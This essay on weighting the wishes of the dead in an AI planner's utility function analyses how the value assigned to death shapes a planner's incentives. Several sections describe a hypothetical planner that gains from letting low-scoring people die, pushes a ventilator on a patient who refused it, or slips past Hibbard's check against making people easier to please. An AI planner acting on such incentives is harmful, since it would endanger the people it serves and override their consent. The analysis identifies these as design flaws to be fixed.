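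The view that the wishes of the dead never count is hard to defend without accepting the experience requirement, which also rules out many wishes of the living. To test the view that past wishes always count in full, Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines Tom, who doesn't mind whether he sells his late parents' house. His sister once strongly opposed a sale but now mildly favours one. If her stronger, older preference counts in full, Tom should keep the house against her present wishes. In a more extreme case, someone must choose between a world of living beings who have the pleasures they want and an empty world that contains everything its former inhabitants wanted. If the dead wanted those things strongly enough, giving their wishes equal weight favours the empty world.

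The remaining option is to count the wishes of the dead sometimes, perhaps giving old preferences less weight. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that the reduced weight needs a justification and that he can't find one. He also rejects counting old preferences only when they don't compete with present ones. On G. E. Moore's view, intrinsic value depends only on a thing's own nature, so satisfying an old wish can't lose its intrinsic value because somebody now wants something else. This is a problem for a theory of value, but less of one for a designer, who may choose a planner's weights for practical reasons.

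Heathwood recounts that Richard Brandt defended a desire theory of welfare in 1979 but had decided by 1982 that no version could deal with desires that change, such as his son's wish to ride a roller coaster at fifty. A rule that excluded all old preferences would avoid this problem, but it would exclude Ada's wish as well as the one Tom's sister gave up.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that he spends fifty years working and paying to save Venice, then becomes absorbed in something else and stops caring about the city. If his old desires count according to their strength and duration, it may be irrational for him to stop paying, even though he will never again want to pay. From the ages of 7 to 24, he also wanted to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. Most people would find it hard to believe that this old desire gives him a strong reason to write poems now.

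### Dying with a desire

Ada never stopped wanting the oak to stand. Parfit considers the reply that people can ignore desires they dropped because they changed their minds, whereas death ends a desire "without a change of mind". He finds it plausible that people can ignore a past desire that rested on a judgement about what is worthwhile, since they now reject that judgement. But he lost his wish to be a poet without coming to think less of poetry. If that wish no longer counts either, a change of mind doesn't fully explain why old desires stop counting.

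Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, distinguishes abandoning a desire from losing it through death or sudden brain damage. Asker cites Krister Bykvist and Parfit, who suggest that desires expressing ideals, such as a wish to stay committed to one's religion, often don't depend on the person still having them later. If so, something else has to explain why they stop counting when the person drops them. In one example, Alex wants a certain poem read at his funeral, changes his mind after careful thought, and dies wanting a different one. It seems clear that his family should read the second poem, but they would have no reason to prefer it if both wishes counted equally. Asker compares this to a will, which a person can replace by making a new one but which her death doesn't cancel. On this account, a person can abandon a desire without noticing that she has changed her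 mind, which might cover Parfit's wish to be a poet. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, likewise argues that Parfit can dismiss desires that people no longer care about without becoming indifferent to what happens after death.

In *What We Owe Past Selves*, Munch reasons in the opposite direction, from the assumption that the living should respect the privacy of the dead to the conclusion that people sometimes ought to respect the privacy of their own past selves. If a similar argument worked for desires, a designer who honours Ada's wish might also have to honour the one Tom's sister gave up. But the cases differ because Tom's sister can release him from her old wish, as people can release each other from promises, and nobody can do that for Ada.

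Douglas Portmore raises a harder problem for the last-wish rule. If Alex keeps switching between the two poems, the wish that counts depends on which day he dies. Asker replies that the rule gives only a sufficient condition for harm, so it doesn't imply that frustrating his other wish is harmless. This reply is enough to defend the existence of posthumous harm, but a planner needs a weight for every wish. One solution would be to average Alex's views over his last few years. That would also reduce what a planner could gain by changing Alex's mind shortly before he dies.

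In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom argues that, other things being equal, a desire's weight is proportional to how long the person held it, and that a desire counts no less for being in the past. In his example, Alice and Bob each live for two hours, and somebody paints a wall after they are dead. Alice always wanted it yellow. Bob wanted it blue for the first hour and green for the second. Bostrom chooses yellow because it gives Alice everything she wanted, while blue or green would give Bob only half of what he wanted.

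The principle seems to imply that a sailor who always wanted a burial at sea, but asked for the churchyard in his last week, should be buried at sea. Bostrom points out that in real life the later wish may be better informed, and that the role of whoever arranges the funeral may be to carry out last wishes rather than to maximise satisfaction. But he accepts the burial at sea if all such considerations are removed. People who are sure about Alex's poem will probably find that conclusion hard to believe.

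Bostrom's principle favours Ben in the household case. Suppose Ada cared about the oak for 40 years, and Ben will have wanted the light for 50 by the end of his life. Multiplying the earlier values by these durations gives about 64 for the oak and 70 for the light. Ada's total stops growing when she dies. Bostrom counts only time that a person experiences, because otherwise someone could strengthen their claim to a throne by sleeping for thousands of years.

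He also argues that a desire's weight can't depend on whether it is past, because under special relativity observers moving at different speeds may disagree about which events are past. This argument has little force in the garden case, because all observers agree that Ada died before any felling the planner orders after learning of her death.

### Equal weight and declining weight

Suppose the planner serves a whole country instead of one household. The population stays at N, and 1% of it dies each year. If the planner keeps each person's function after death and weights all functions equally, the dead have as much total weight as the living after a century. The living have a third of the total weight after two centuries and a sixth after five.

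A designer could instead let each dead person's weight halve every h years. Someone who died t years ago then has a weight of 2^(−t/h), and the combined weight of the dead settles at

0.01·N × ∫ 2^(−t/h) dt = 0.01·N·h / ln 2

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity and ln 2 is about 0.693. For h = 10, the total is about 0.14N, so all the dead together count for about as much as a seventh of the living.

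| Halving period h | Weight of the dead after 100 years | After 500 years | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.14N | 0.14N | 0.14N |
| 50 years | 0.54N | 0.72N | 0.72N |
| 100 years | 0.72N | 1.40N | 1.44N |
| No decline | 1.00N | 5.00N | None |

The results also depend on population growth. If the population grew by 1% a year while 1% still died, the number of dead would approach the number of living but never exceed it, even if their weights never declined. In a shrinking population, the dead would outnumber the living sooner than in a stable one.

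These totals overstate the influence of the dead on most questions, because many of their desires applied only while they were alive and their lasting wishes often conflict. They have the most influence where they agreed. Suppose a village of 1,000 is deciding whether to build homes on its common, and everyone's preference is equally strong. Of the living, 700 want the homes and 300 want to keep the common. Of the 1,000 people who died in the past century, 800 wanted to keep it and 200 would have built on it. With equal weights, keeping the common wins by 1,100 to 900. With h = 10, building the homes wins by about 729 to 415. If the dead of every period were divided in the same way, the total would eventually favor keeping the common as more of them were counted, for any h above about 46 years.

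A short halving period gives the oak little protection. Ada's 1.61 falls below Ben's 1.4 after about two years if h is 10, and after about ten years if h is 50. She wanted the tree to outlive her, perhaps by a century, but Ben would only have to wait until her figure fell below his.

### What could justify a particular rate

Growing uncertainty about what Ada would want now should make the planner less confident in its estimate of her wishes, but it isn't a reason for those wishes, once estimated, to count less over time.

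Another possible reason is that Ada cared less about distant years. Bostrom notes that economists usually assume people discount their future welfare at a steady rate. If Ada gave each year 5% less weight than the one before, the weight would halve about every 13.5 years. But her utility function should already include that discount, so separately reducing the weight of her wishes after her death would count it twice. The reduction would also be wrong for anyone who doesn't discount this way, such as a person who endows a cathedral.

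An agreement between generations might do better. In a stable population where 1% die each year, people live for 100 years on average. With h = 10, each person gives up about 13% of the total weight to the dead throughout her life and gets the equivalent of 14 years of full weight after her death. The arrangement resembles a state pension and has similar flaws. The first generation gains the most, because there are no retained functions when the planner starts, and later generations have to give up more if the population shrinks. Future people can't agree to the arrangement in advance. A designer would also have to choose a single h for everyone, although people who care a great deal about what happens after they die would choose a longer one and people who don't would choose zero.

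### What the living gain

People may make better use of their lives if they trust that others will honor their wishes after they die. Partridge made this argument about wills. A commenter on the online essay *What We Owe the Past* finds preference utilitarianism implausible but accepts that societies probably work more smoothly when people have good reason to expect their wishes to be honored.

Suppose Ada can buy a treatment that would protect the oak for a century. Buying it would lower her utility by 1 unit, and she values the oak's survival after her death at 1.79. She should buy it only if she thinks the tree has at least a 1/1.79, or about 56%, chance of being left standing. If the planner is known to delete people's functions when they die, she has no reason to buy it. Such a planner would also discourage cooperation. A neighbour might let Ada's contractors use his land now if she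 promises that his children can use her path later, but not if he expects the promise to lapse when she dies.

This argument applies only to wishes that people knew about and relied on, such as bequests, agreements and written instructions. If the planner inferred a wish that Ada never thought about, she can't have relied on the planner to honour it. Secret breaches don't damage trust, as with Ben's private promise. But designers can't count on secrecy, because the same rule would apply to every user, and users could ask how it works.

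It does at least suggest a way to choose h. Researchers could ask people how much they would save, give or plant if the planner promised to protect their wishes for 10, 25 or 50 years. If the amounts were barely higher for 50 years than for 25, incentives would give little reason to protect wishes for longer than 25 years. Such surveys would be less reliable than evidence from what people do, since people can easily say they would plant an oak and then not do it.

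### The prejudices of past centuries

Hibbard argues that an AI should regularly relearn the values of living people, because those values will change as people become richer and better educated. He asks whether anyone would want the present world run according to the "prejudices of past centuries". He thinks a world run by AI systems on people's old values would seem a catastrophe to them.

The objection applies even more strongly to the dead, because a planner can't relearn their functions from them. Suppose someone had switched on an equal-weight planner in 1826. In a stable population, the dead would now have two thirds of the total weight, and many of them thought that women shouldn't vote. With h = 10, anyone who died before 1926 would instead have less than a thousandth of a living person's weight.

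*What We Owe the Past* accepts that there has been moral progress, but still argues for giving weight to the wishes of the dead. It asks the reader to imagine being a conservationist who leaves a trust fund to save rainforests. A later generation cares only about making the world cuter, and spends the fund on wiping out 99.99% of species. The conservationist would see this as vandalism, though the people doing it would presumably see it as progress. Anyone who hopes her descendants will respect her values therefore has some reason to respect those of her ancestors.

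But the living can't treat every inherited value as equally sound. Parfit argues that a person who believes her values can be better or worse justified must give priority to the ones she now accepts, and can't give the same weight to values she thinks contemptible. He also takes seriously the objection that it is arrogant to assume one is right. That objection gives a generation a reason to consider its ancestors' views, but it can do so by reading their arguments, without counting their wishes alongside its own.

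The subject of the wish matters too. Ada's wish concerns a tree she looked after. If she had wanted Ben never to remarry, the planner would be helping her control the rest of his life. In Parfit's Venice example, one version of the desire theory counts the city's destruction after his death as bad for him only if he had worked to save it. A planner with a similar restriction would still give weight to many bequests and projects but would ignore most opinions about how other people should live. The restriction wouldn't exclude every objectionable wish, since some people devote their lives to bad causes.

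### Two limits from property law

Courts and legislatures have dealt with the wishes of the dead for centuries. The rule against perpetuities limits how long someone can leave the future ownership of property uncertain. In its traditional form, a gift is void unless it is certain from the start either to take effect or to fail within 21 years of the death of someone already alive.

*Jee v Audley*, an English case from 1787, shows how strictly courts applied this. Edward Audley left £1,000 to his niece and her descendants. If her line ever died out, the money was to go to whichever daughters of John and Elizabeth Jee were alive at that time. The Jees were elderly and already had four daughters, but the court held that they could in theory have another. That daughter might have inherited long after the permitted period, so the court held the gift to the daughters void from the beginning, without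 needing to decide whether Audley's wish was a good one.

For most new trusts in England and Wales, the Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 replaced the old formula with a fixed period of 125 years. Some American states have gone further, and South Dakota abolished the rule in 1983. These differences suggest that lawmakers haven't found a natural limit either. A trust for the upkeep of a private oak also lacks a beneficiary who could enforce it. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many American states have adopted, allows such trusts but generally limits them to 21 years.

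A planner could use a cut-off of this kind, giving each dead person full weight for k years and then none. In the stable population, the dead would have a combined weight of 0.01·N·k, which is 0.21N for a 21-year cut-off and 1.25N for a 125-year one. The 21-year cut-off gives the dead the same total influence as a gradual decline with h of about 14.6, but it is much easier to plan around, because Ada would know how long the oak was safe.

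The doctrine of cy-près, from the Law French for "as near as possible", lets a court redirect a charitable gift to a similar purpose when the original one has failed. Francis Jackson, an abolitionist from Boston, died in 1861 and left money to campaign against slavery and to help fugitive slaves. By the time the Massachusetts court decided *Jackson v. Phillips* in 1867, the United States had abolished slavery, so the court redirected the money to help freed slaves and poor Black people in and around Boston. Jackson had also left money to campaign for women's rights, but the court held that this wasn't a charitable purpose because it aimed to change the law. Whoever interprets an old wish may have prejudices too.

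Reforms have made it easier to redirect charitable gifts. The Uniform Trust Code lets courts redirect a gift when its purpose has become wasteful, as well as when it has become unlawful, impracticable or impossible. In England and Wales, the Charities Act 2006 required courts and the charity regulator to consider the spirit of the original gift alongside present social and economic conditions. Under both laws, however, a court normally can't redirect a gift just because it has thought of a better use for the money.

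A planner could treat Ada's wish the same way. If the disease kills the oak, the rest of her bequest could pay for a sapling grown from one of its acorns, planted where it won't shade Ben's kitchen. How close that comes to what she wanted depends on whether she loved that particular tree or just wanted an oak in the garden. Her payments to the tree surgeon fit either explanation.

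## How the value assigned to a dead person changes the planner's choices

A designer who decides that Ada's wishes stop counting when she dies must still choose a value to replace her score. Because the planner can predict deaths and affect when they happen, that value also determines what the planner gains or loses when someone dies.

### The time of judging

In simplified notation, the average that Hibbard uses to score a possible future is

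U(x, z) = Σ u_d(x, z) / N

where the sum runs over the N people on the planner's list, z is the predicted future, x is the judging time, and u_d(x, z) is the score that the model of person d, as she is at x, gives to z. Whether Hibbard's zero applies depends only on x:

| Ada at the judging time | Ada in the future she judges | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | Alive | Whatever her model gives |
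| Alive | Dead | Whatever her model gives |
| Dead | Alive or dead | 0 |

When Hibbard's planner chooses an action, the judging time x is the present. Suppose Ada has collapsed and the planner is deciding whether to call an ambulance. Ada, as she is today, judges the future in which nobody calls one. If she wants to live, she may give that future a value of 0.02, and the planner will call. The zero assigned to dead people doesn't apply, because she is alive at the judging time.

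The value assigned to Ada after her death starts to matter when the judging time, x, can fall after she dies. Each time the planner relearns people's values, x moves forward. If the planner predicts the scores it will use after each update, those scores will include some from times when Ada is dead. The value the designer assigns her at those times then affects whether the planner calls the ambulance now.

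### Deaths the planner can foresee

Suppose a planner of this kind expects Ada, who is ill and unhappy, to score the coming year at 0.2 if she lives. It expects Ben to score the year at 0.8 whether she lives or not. (Grief would lower his score, but I leave it out to isolate the effect of each rule.) If Ada lives, the average is 0.5. If she dies and the planner enters a zero for her, the average falls to 0.4. If it keeps her last score, also 0.2, the average stays at 0.5. If it removes her from the list, only Ben's score is left and the average rises to 0.8.

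Removal therefore rewards the planner for Ada's death. Hibbard warns that simply removing the dead could lead a planner to cause the deaths of people with low scores. (Removing people only once they have actually died doesn't create this incentive, though it has a different problem.)

The fault comes from removing the dead person and then averaging the remaining scores. Removing a below-average score raises the average. If the planner added the scores instead, the total would fall from 1.0 to 0.8 when Ada died, whether the planner entered a zero for her or removed her. The choice between a sum and an average matters here because a death changes the set of people.

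Philosophers who compare populations of different sizes have long known about this problem. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, calls it the Early Death objection to the view that a higher average level of well-being makes a population better, and answers it by averaging over whole lives rather than over how people are doing at the moment. If Ada's remaining years would be mediocre but still worth having, an early death makes her life as a whole worse and so lowers the average.

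This works only if the planner counts each life once. In Grill's example, one person lives to 80 with a lifetime well-being of 90. Another can live to 80 with a well-being of 50 or die at 70 with 48. Over whole lives, the early death lowers the average from 70 to 69. But the result changes if we average the same lifetime figures each year over the people alive that year, then add up the yearly averages. If both live to 80, the total is 80 × 70 = 5,600. If one dies at 70, it is 70 × 69 + 10 × 90 = 5,730. The early death looks like an improvement because the person with lower well-being is left out of the last ten averages. Grill avoids this by counting each life only in the year it begins. A planner would make the same mistake if it scored whole lives but removed people from its calculation when they died.

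If the planner keeps Ada's last score after she dies, her death changes nothing by itself, but the planner has a reason to let her die while she is still happy if her score is about to fall. Suppose she is well today and scores the present at 0.7, but an illness will bring her down to 0.2 within the year. If she dies today, the planner keeps the 0.7 and the average stays at 0.75. If she lives, the average falls to 0.5.

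A zero never has this effect on Hibbard's scale, because no living person can score below it. If Ada dies, the planner always loses whatever she would have scored. But this protects people unequally. Her death would lower the average by 0.1, while Ben's would lower it by 0.4, so a planner with one ambulance would send it to Ben. Most people would think an unhappy woman has as strong a claim to an ambulance as a happy man.

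If a dead person is assigned a value of zero, the planner can also favor a death when other people gain more in total than the person who dies loses. Suppose Ada lives in a house with ten other people, each of whom would score 0.03 higher if her room and the money for her care went to them. Together they would gain 0.3 and she would lose 0.2, so the planner would prefer the future in which she dies. It wouldn't if the others were horrified by the idea and scored that future low. Hibbard relies on people to do this, and expects an accurate planner to avoid futures that a large majority dislike.

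### Protecting the worst off

One way to give Ada more protection is to judge a plan by whoever scores it lowest. Hibbard considers this because of John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* that social and economic inequalities should benefit the people who are worst off. The formula becomes

U(x, z) = min u_d(x, z)

so a planner that maximises it works only for the least satisfied person on the list.

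With both people alive, the minimum is Ada's 0.2. If she dies and the planner enters a zero for her, the minimum is 0 and nothing that happens to Ben can change it, so the planner would be indifferent between feeding him and letting him starve. If it keeps her last score, it can't raise the minimum above 0.2, and it would ignore any harm that left Ben at 0.2 or higher. Removing Ada, or entering a number higher than her last score, lets the minimum rise above 0.2 but rewards the planner for her death.

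Hibbard concludes that there is no good way to value the dead when a planner scores plans by the minimum value across people. The problem gets worse as the planner serves more people. In a whole country, somebody will die this week whatever the planner does, so assigning 0 to the dead would make the minimum 0 for every plan.

He also has political and practical objections to the minimum. Even the most progressive societies don't exclude everyone but the worst off from help, and one person whom nothing could satisfy would hold the result down for everybody else. He settles on a concave average:

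U(x, z) = Σ f(u_d(x, z)) / N

Here f is a curve that rises but gets less steep, so raising a low score adds more than raising a high score by the same amount. Hibbard compares it to progressive taxation. He doesn't specify a curve, but f(u) = (3u − u²)/2 has this shape. With this curve, raising Ada from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.125 before averaging, while raising Ben from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.065.

| What the planner enters for Ada | Average | Minimum | Concave average |
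|---|---|---|---|
| She lives and scores 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| She dies: zero | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| She dies: last score | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| She dies: a fixed 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| She dies: removal | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The concave average avoids paralysis because each person's score still adds something. It also raises the loss from Ada's death from 0.10 to 0.14. It doesn't make removal safe, and it only partly corrects the inequality between Ada and Ben, since the loss from Ben's death would be 0.44.

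Hibbard's most developed design has a further weakness, which he doesn't discuss. In that design, people judge each action as they were just before it, and a check is meant to stop the planner from making people easier to please. The check compares how people before the action and people at later times would score the same events. In its strictest form, the action gets no credit if the later scores are ever higher on average. Suppose the average score before an action is 0.5, and Ada dies just as the action makes Ben rate everything at 1.0. With a zero for Ada, the later average is (0 + 1.0)/2 = 0.5, so the check doesn't detect the change in Ben. Comparing each person's scores separately, and leaving out anyone who died in between, would fix this.

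### After Ada has died

Once Ada is dead, no plan can change that, so the rules that differed so much before her death mostly agree. The remaining difference is that a fixed score assigns her the same number under every plan, while a retained function still ranks the plans as she would have.

Suppose the only question left is whether Ben should fell the oak. Ada's model assigns a value of 0.9 to a future in which the tree stands and 0.1 to one in which Ben fells it. Ben assigns these futures values of 0.4 and 0.8, respectively.

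| Entry for Ada | Keep the oak | Fell the oak | The planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained function | 0.65 | 0.45 | Keep |
| Fixed score of 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Fell |
| Fixed score of 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.65 | Fell |
| Fixed score of 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | Fell |
| Removal | 0.40 | 0.80 | Fell |

Any fixed score c for Ada adds c/2 to both plans, so felling the oak always scores 0.2 higher. A designer who enters a 1 for her out of respect would give her no more influence than one who enters a 0. Hibbard notes that a living person who gives every future the same value also has no effect on the planner's choices.

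So "keep her last score" is ambiguous. It could mean keeping the last number she produced, which is a fixed score and gives Ben his light, or keeping the last version of her function, which leaves the oak standing. In a program, it would be easy to confuse storing the result of a calculation with storing the calculation itself.

Fixed scores cancel out only if the planner uses the average solely to compare plans. Suppose its designer has it subtract 0.25 from any plan that does something irreversible. If the planner has removed Ada, felling the oak raises the average by 0.4, which exceeds the deduction, so the planner fells it. If it keeps her on the list at zero, the average rises by only 0.2 and the tree stays. Ada's wishes have no effect in either case, but including her zero halves the weight of Ben's. After a few generations, the many zeros on the list could make the planner less likely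 to choose any plan that helps the living but carries a fixed deduction.

If the planner could revive Ada, giving the dead a fixed score would also no longer make her score the same under every plan. If that fixed score were zero, the planner would gain by reviving her as long as she went on to score above zero. People who hope to revive preserved brains may welcome this. But Ada may not have wanted to come back, and the zero doesn't take her wishes into account.

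### Why zero is not neutral

The effect of assigning zero to death depends on the range of the scale, even though zero may seem neutral. Hibbard's scale runs from 0 to 1, so a death valued at 0 ranks equal to the worst future anyone can describe. On a scale from −1 to 0, it would rank equal to the best.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove how much this can matter. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that nobody could actually build. At each step it takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and tries to maximise its total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. For technical reasons, the probabilities it gives to its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies, meaning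 that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions:

P(death now) = 1 − Σ P(e | history, action)

where the sum runs over every observation e that could come next.

The paper then shows that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying in this sense has the same value as entering a state that it can never leave and that gives a reward of 0 at every step. The agent multiplies each reward by its probability and adds up the results, so leaving an outcome out of the sum has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. The designer has therefore implicitly set the value of death at zero.

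Two further theorems cover a version of the agent that knows its true environment and has at least one action with a nonzero value. If rewards can't be negative, the agent will never take an action that is certain to kill it at once, because that action is worth 0 and some other action is worth more. If all rewards are negative, it will take a fatal action whenever there is one, because every action that lets it survive is worth less than 0.

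This is surprising because adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example where it does. At each step, an agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 1, or a dangerous one that gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1, and always taking the dangerous one is worth 2/3.

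Now subtract 3 from both rewards, so that safety pays −2 and danger pays −1.

| Rewards | Value of death per step | Always safe | Always dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| −2 and −1 | 0 | −2 | −1/3 |
| −2 and −1 | −3 | −2 | −7/3 |

In the middle row, death still has a value of zero, so the agent prefers danger because an early death avoids the negative rewards. In the last row, the designer has also lowered the value of death by 3, and the agent prefers safety again. Shifting the rewards changes how dying compares with surviving unless the value of death shifts by the same amount.

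Wyeth and Hutter argue that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next is just as natural as interpreting it as death. They know of no strong argument that this probability tends to match an agent's real chance of dying. Anyone who does interpret it as death has to assign a value to histories that stop.

Ada's planner differs from AIXI in two ways. It predicts her death as an ordinary event, so nobody has to interpret missing probability. It also survives her and can learn from what happened, whereas AIXI can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that keeps surviving real dangers becomes increasingly confident that its environment is safe. But the arithmetic behind the theorems about reward also applies to the planner. Ada contributes one term to its total, and that term becomes zero when she dies. If Ben's scores stay the same,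 the planner will favor keeping her alive when her living scores would be positive and letting or making her die when they would be negative.

Engineers have run into this problem with much simpler systems. In adversarial imitation learning, a program learns a task by imitating an expert, and its reward depends on how hard it is for a second program to tell its behavior from the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) that many of these methods implicitly give zero reward once a task has ended. If all the other rewards are positive, the learner gets more reward by delaying the end.

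One example is a task that an expert completes in two moves. With typical reward values, finishing as the expert does is worth about 0.77, while going back to the start once and then finishing is worth about 1.06, so the learner keeps returning to the start instead of finishing promptly. With negative rewards, learners tend to end the task early to avoid further losses. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these tendencies survival bias and termination bias, and traces both to the same implicit zero.

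Kostrikov and colleagues learn a reward for the finished state from the expert's behaviour instead of assuming that it is zero. A planner could similarly learn from Ada how she would compare being dead with the ways she might live.

### When Ada refuses treatment

Suppose Ada is dying. She can spend a week at home, which she would score at 0.6, and then die. If she goes to hospital, a ventilator could keep her alive for 20 weeks, each of which she would score at 0.05. She refuses the ventilator. The planner looks 20 weeks ahead, gives each week equal weight and expects Ben's scores to be the same either way.

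If the planner uses the living Ada's judgement throughout, it respects her refusal, because she prefers the future in which she dies at home. If it instead assigns zero to each week after her death, going home is worth 0.6 and the ventilator is worth 20 × 0.05 = 1.0, so the planner will try to get her onto the ventilator. It will push for any treatment that adds more than 12 weeks worth 0.05 each, however clearly she has refused.

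Changing the scale fixes this case but leads the planner to the wrong choice in another. Suppose that Ada had pneumonia in an earlier year. Without antibiotics, she would have had one bad week, scored at 0.3, and then died. With antibiotics, she would have had 20 weeks at 0.7, and she wanted those weeks. If the designer subtracts 1 from the score of each week she is alive and leaves death at zero, the 20 good weeks total −6.0 and the bad week followed by death totals −0.7, so the planner would withhold the antibiotics.

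| Entry for each week after death | The ventilator she refuses | The antibiotics she wants |
|---|---|---|
| 0, living scores from 0 to 1 | Ventilator (1.0 against 0.6) | Antibiotics (14.0 against 0.3) |
| 0, living scores from −1 to 0 | Home (−0.4 against −19.0) | No antibiotics (−0.7 against −6.0) |
| 0.5, living scores from 0 to 1 | Home (10.1 against 1.0) | Antibiotics (14.0 against 9.8) |

The 0.5 in the last row is Ada's own figure. While she was well, the planner asked her how good a week would have to be for her to prefer living through it to being dead. The planner does what she wants in both cases only when it uses this value.

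An engineer might deliberately set the entry for death too low, to be safe. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) questions the standard practice of using zero after the end of a task to mean "no information", because zero is too low if all rewards are positive and too high if they are all negative. It proposes an entry that is deliberately low whatever the rewards are. That makes sense for a robot whose task usually ends because it has fallen over. In Ada's case, a low entry would push the planner towards avoiding death, which would be right for the decision about antibiotics but wrong for the one about the ventilator.

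Using her own figure also has drawbacks. She might give a high one because she is depressed, or because Ben has let her know what her care costs. Her figure also makes most of the total depend on the weeks after her death. In the last row of the table, those 19 weeks contribute 9.5 of the 10.1 points for going home, and the week itself contributes only 0.6. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* describes a similar danger for learned end rewards. If most of the reward comes from having finished, a learner may stop distinguishing good ways of finishing from bad ones. A planner that works with rough estimates might likewise pay too little attention to whether Ada's last week is comfortable.

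A more serious drawback is that assigning any value above zero to Ada after her death can make her death count as a gain. If she scores her weeks at 0.4 and the value after death is 0.5, the planner's total rises if she dies, even if she has never asked to. The numbers don't distinguish between letting her die because she refused a ventilator and withholding her medicine without asking. A designer would need to add a rule that the planner can stop trying to keep Ada alive only if she herself refuses treatment while competent. The value assigned after death would then matter much less, since the planner could ask her about the ventilator.

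The retained function also handles both cases correctly if it is accurate, because it always uses the living Ada's judgement. She would score a future in which she died of untreated pneumonia very low. But her preference about the oak would then still count too. A designer who wants Ada to decide about the ventilator and Ben to decide about the garden can't get both from a single entry for the dead. The designer could use the living Ada's judgement for everything up to her death and a fixed score afterwards, but the planner's aims would then change on the day she dies.

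### Death as a loss in itself

So far, how bad the planner rates Ada's death has been a side effect of the number the designer entered for her. A designer could instead start from an account of why death is bad and choose the number to match it.

The deprivation account is the most widely accepted. It holds that death is bad for a person because it deprives her of good life she would otherwise have had. If Ada would have lived for five more years at 0.7 each, she loses 3.5 by dying. A woman of 25 with sixty such years ahead of her would lose 42. A planner that enters a zero for each year after death gets the same figures, provided that zero marks the point at which life stops being worth living. After the time when Ada would have died anyway, both plans contain zeros, so the difference between them stops growing. On this account, she need not lose anything by refusing the ventilator, since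 the weeks it would have added weren't good ones.

The simplest version implies that the worst time to die is at the start of life, when a person has the most to lose. Many people find this hard to accept, especially if it means that the death of a fetus is a greater misfortune than the death of a young adult. McMahan reduces the loss when the person who dies has only weak psychological ties to the person who would have enjoyed the later years. A newborn, for example, has almost no memories or plans to connect her to herself at forty. The same adjustment would reduce the loss for someone with advanced dementia. To apply it, a planner would need a measure of those ties in addition to the scores.

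The account measures how much a person loses by dying, and it is a poor guide to whether somebody may kill her. If Ada has one day left, which she will spend in bed, she loses about 0.002 of a year's full score by dying now. Ben would gain more than that from a very slightly brighter year in the kitchen. Killing Ada would still be a serious wrong, which McMahan explains by the respect people owe her as an autonomous person. For the planner, this is another reason to forbid some actions outright instead of relying on the sums to rule them out.

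Counting the dead as zero also fails to distinguish losing a person from replacing her. If Ada dies and an equally happy new resident takes her place, the sum of everyone's current scores doesn't change. The online discussion *Life Extension versus Replacement* asks why anyone should prefer extending a person's life by 100 years to creating a new person who lives for 100 years. One participant proposes a rule very close to Hibbard's, in which everyone who has ever existed stays in the average and the dead count as zero. Ten living people with 50 units each then have an average of 50. If ten others had also lived and died, the average would be 25.

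The participant likes the result because it favours keeping people alive over replacing them, gives no reason to kill the unhappy, and would support reviving people whose bodies are frozen. Others object that it also counts against new lives. Someone might appear on a distant planet, enjoy ten good years and disappear. She would be glad to have lived and nobody else would be worse off, but she would lower the average forever. Another objector asks whether anybody should ever be born, given that everybody dies. The participant partly accepts this, and suggests dividing the total well-being ever experienced by the number of people who ever exist. A mortal whose life is better than average could then improve the world.

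Kaj Sotala instead proposed a penalty for death itself. He wanted to explain why killing a person and creating an equally happy one is worse than letting the original person live, and why killing someone is worse than never having conceived her. In his proposal, once a person has been born, the utility function subtracts one point from every later state of the world in which she isn't alive.

A single penalty at death would give the planner much less reason to keep Ada alive than a penalty repeated at every moment she is dead. Ada will die at some point, so a planner that doesn't discount the future would lose the same number of points from a single penalty whether she died at 85 or at 90. A planner that loses one point for each year she is dead would lose five more points if she died at 85. The repeated penalty also gives the planner a reason not to kill and replace her, since the new resident's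 happiness doesn't cancel the points lost for Ada.

Within hours, Sotala faced the objection that nobody can live forever, so each birth eventually leads to an endless series of penalties. He first replied that people who are already dead don't matter here, because their penalties apply equally to every possible future and can't change the ranking. That is correct, and it is why a fixed score for Ada has no effect on the oak. But he conceded that the objection holds for people who don't exist yet. A child who lives for 80 years at 0.8 would add 64 points. If the universe lasts for 10¹⁰⁰ years, as Sotala supposed, her death would subtract almost 10¹⁰⁰. Sotala accepted that his proposal failed, because a planner with this penalty would try to prevent all births.

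Discounting solves part of this problem. If each year counts 5% less than the one before, a death today subtracts 20 points in total, but the death of a child born today who will live to 80 subtracts only about 0.3. Her life would be worth about 15.7 points, so the planner would no longer object to her being born. It would still count a happy life as worse than no life if the person died before the age of about 16. Discounting also gives little weight to all distant deaths, including those that the planner could prevent.

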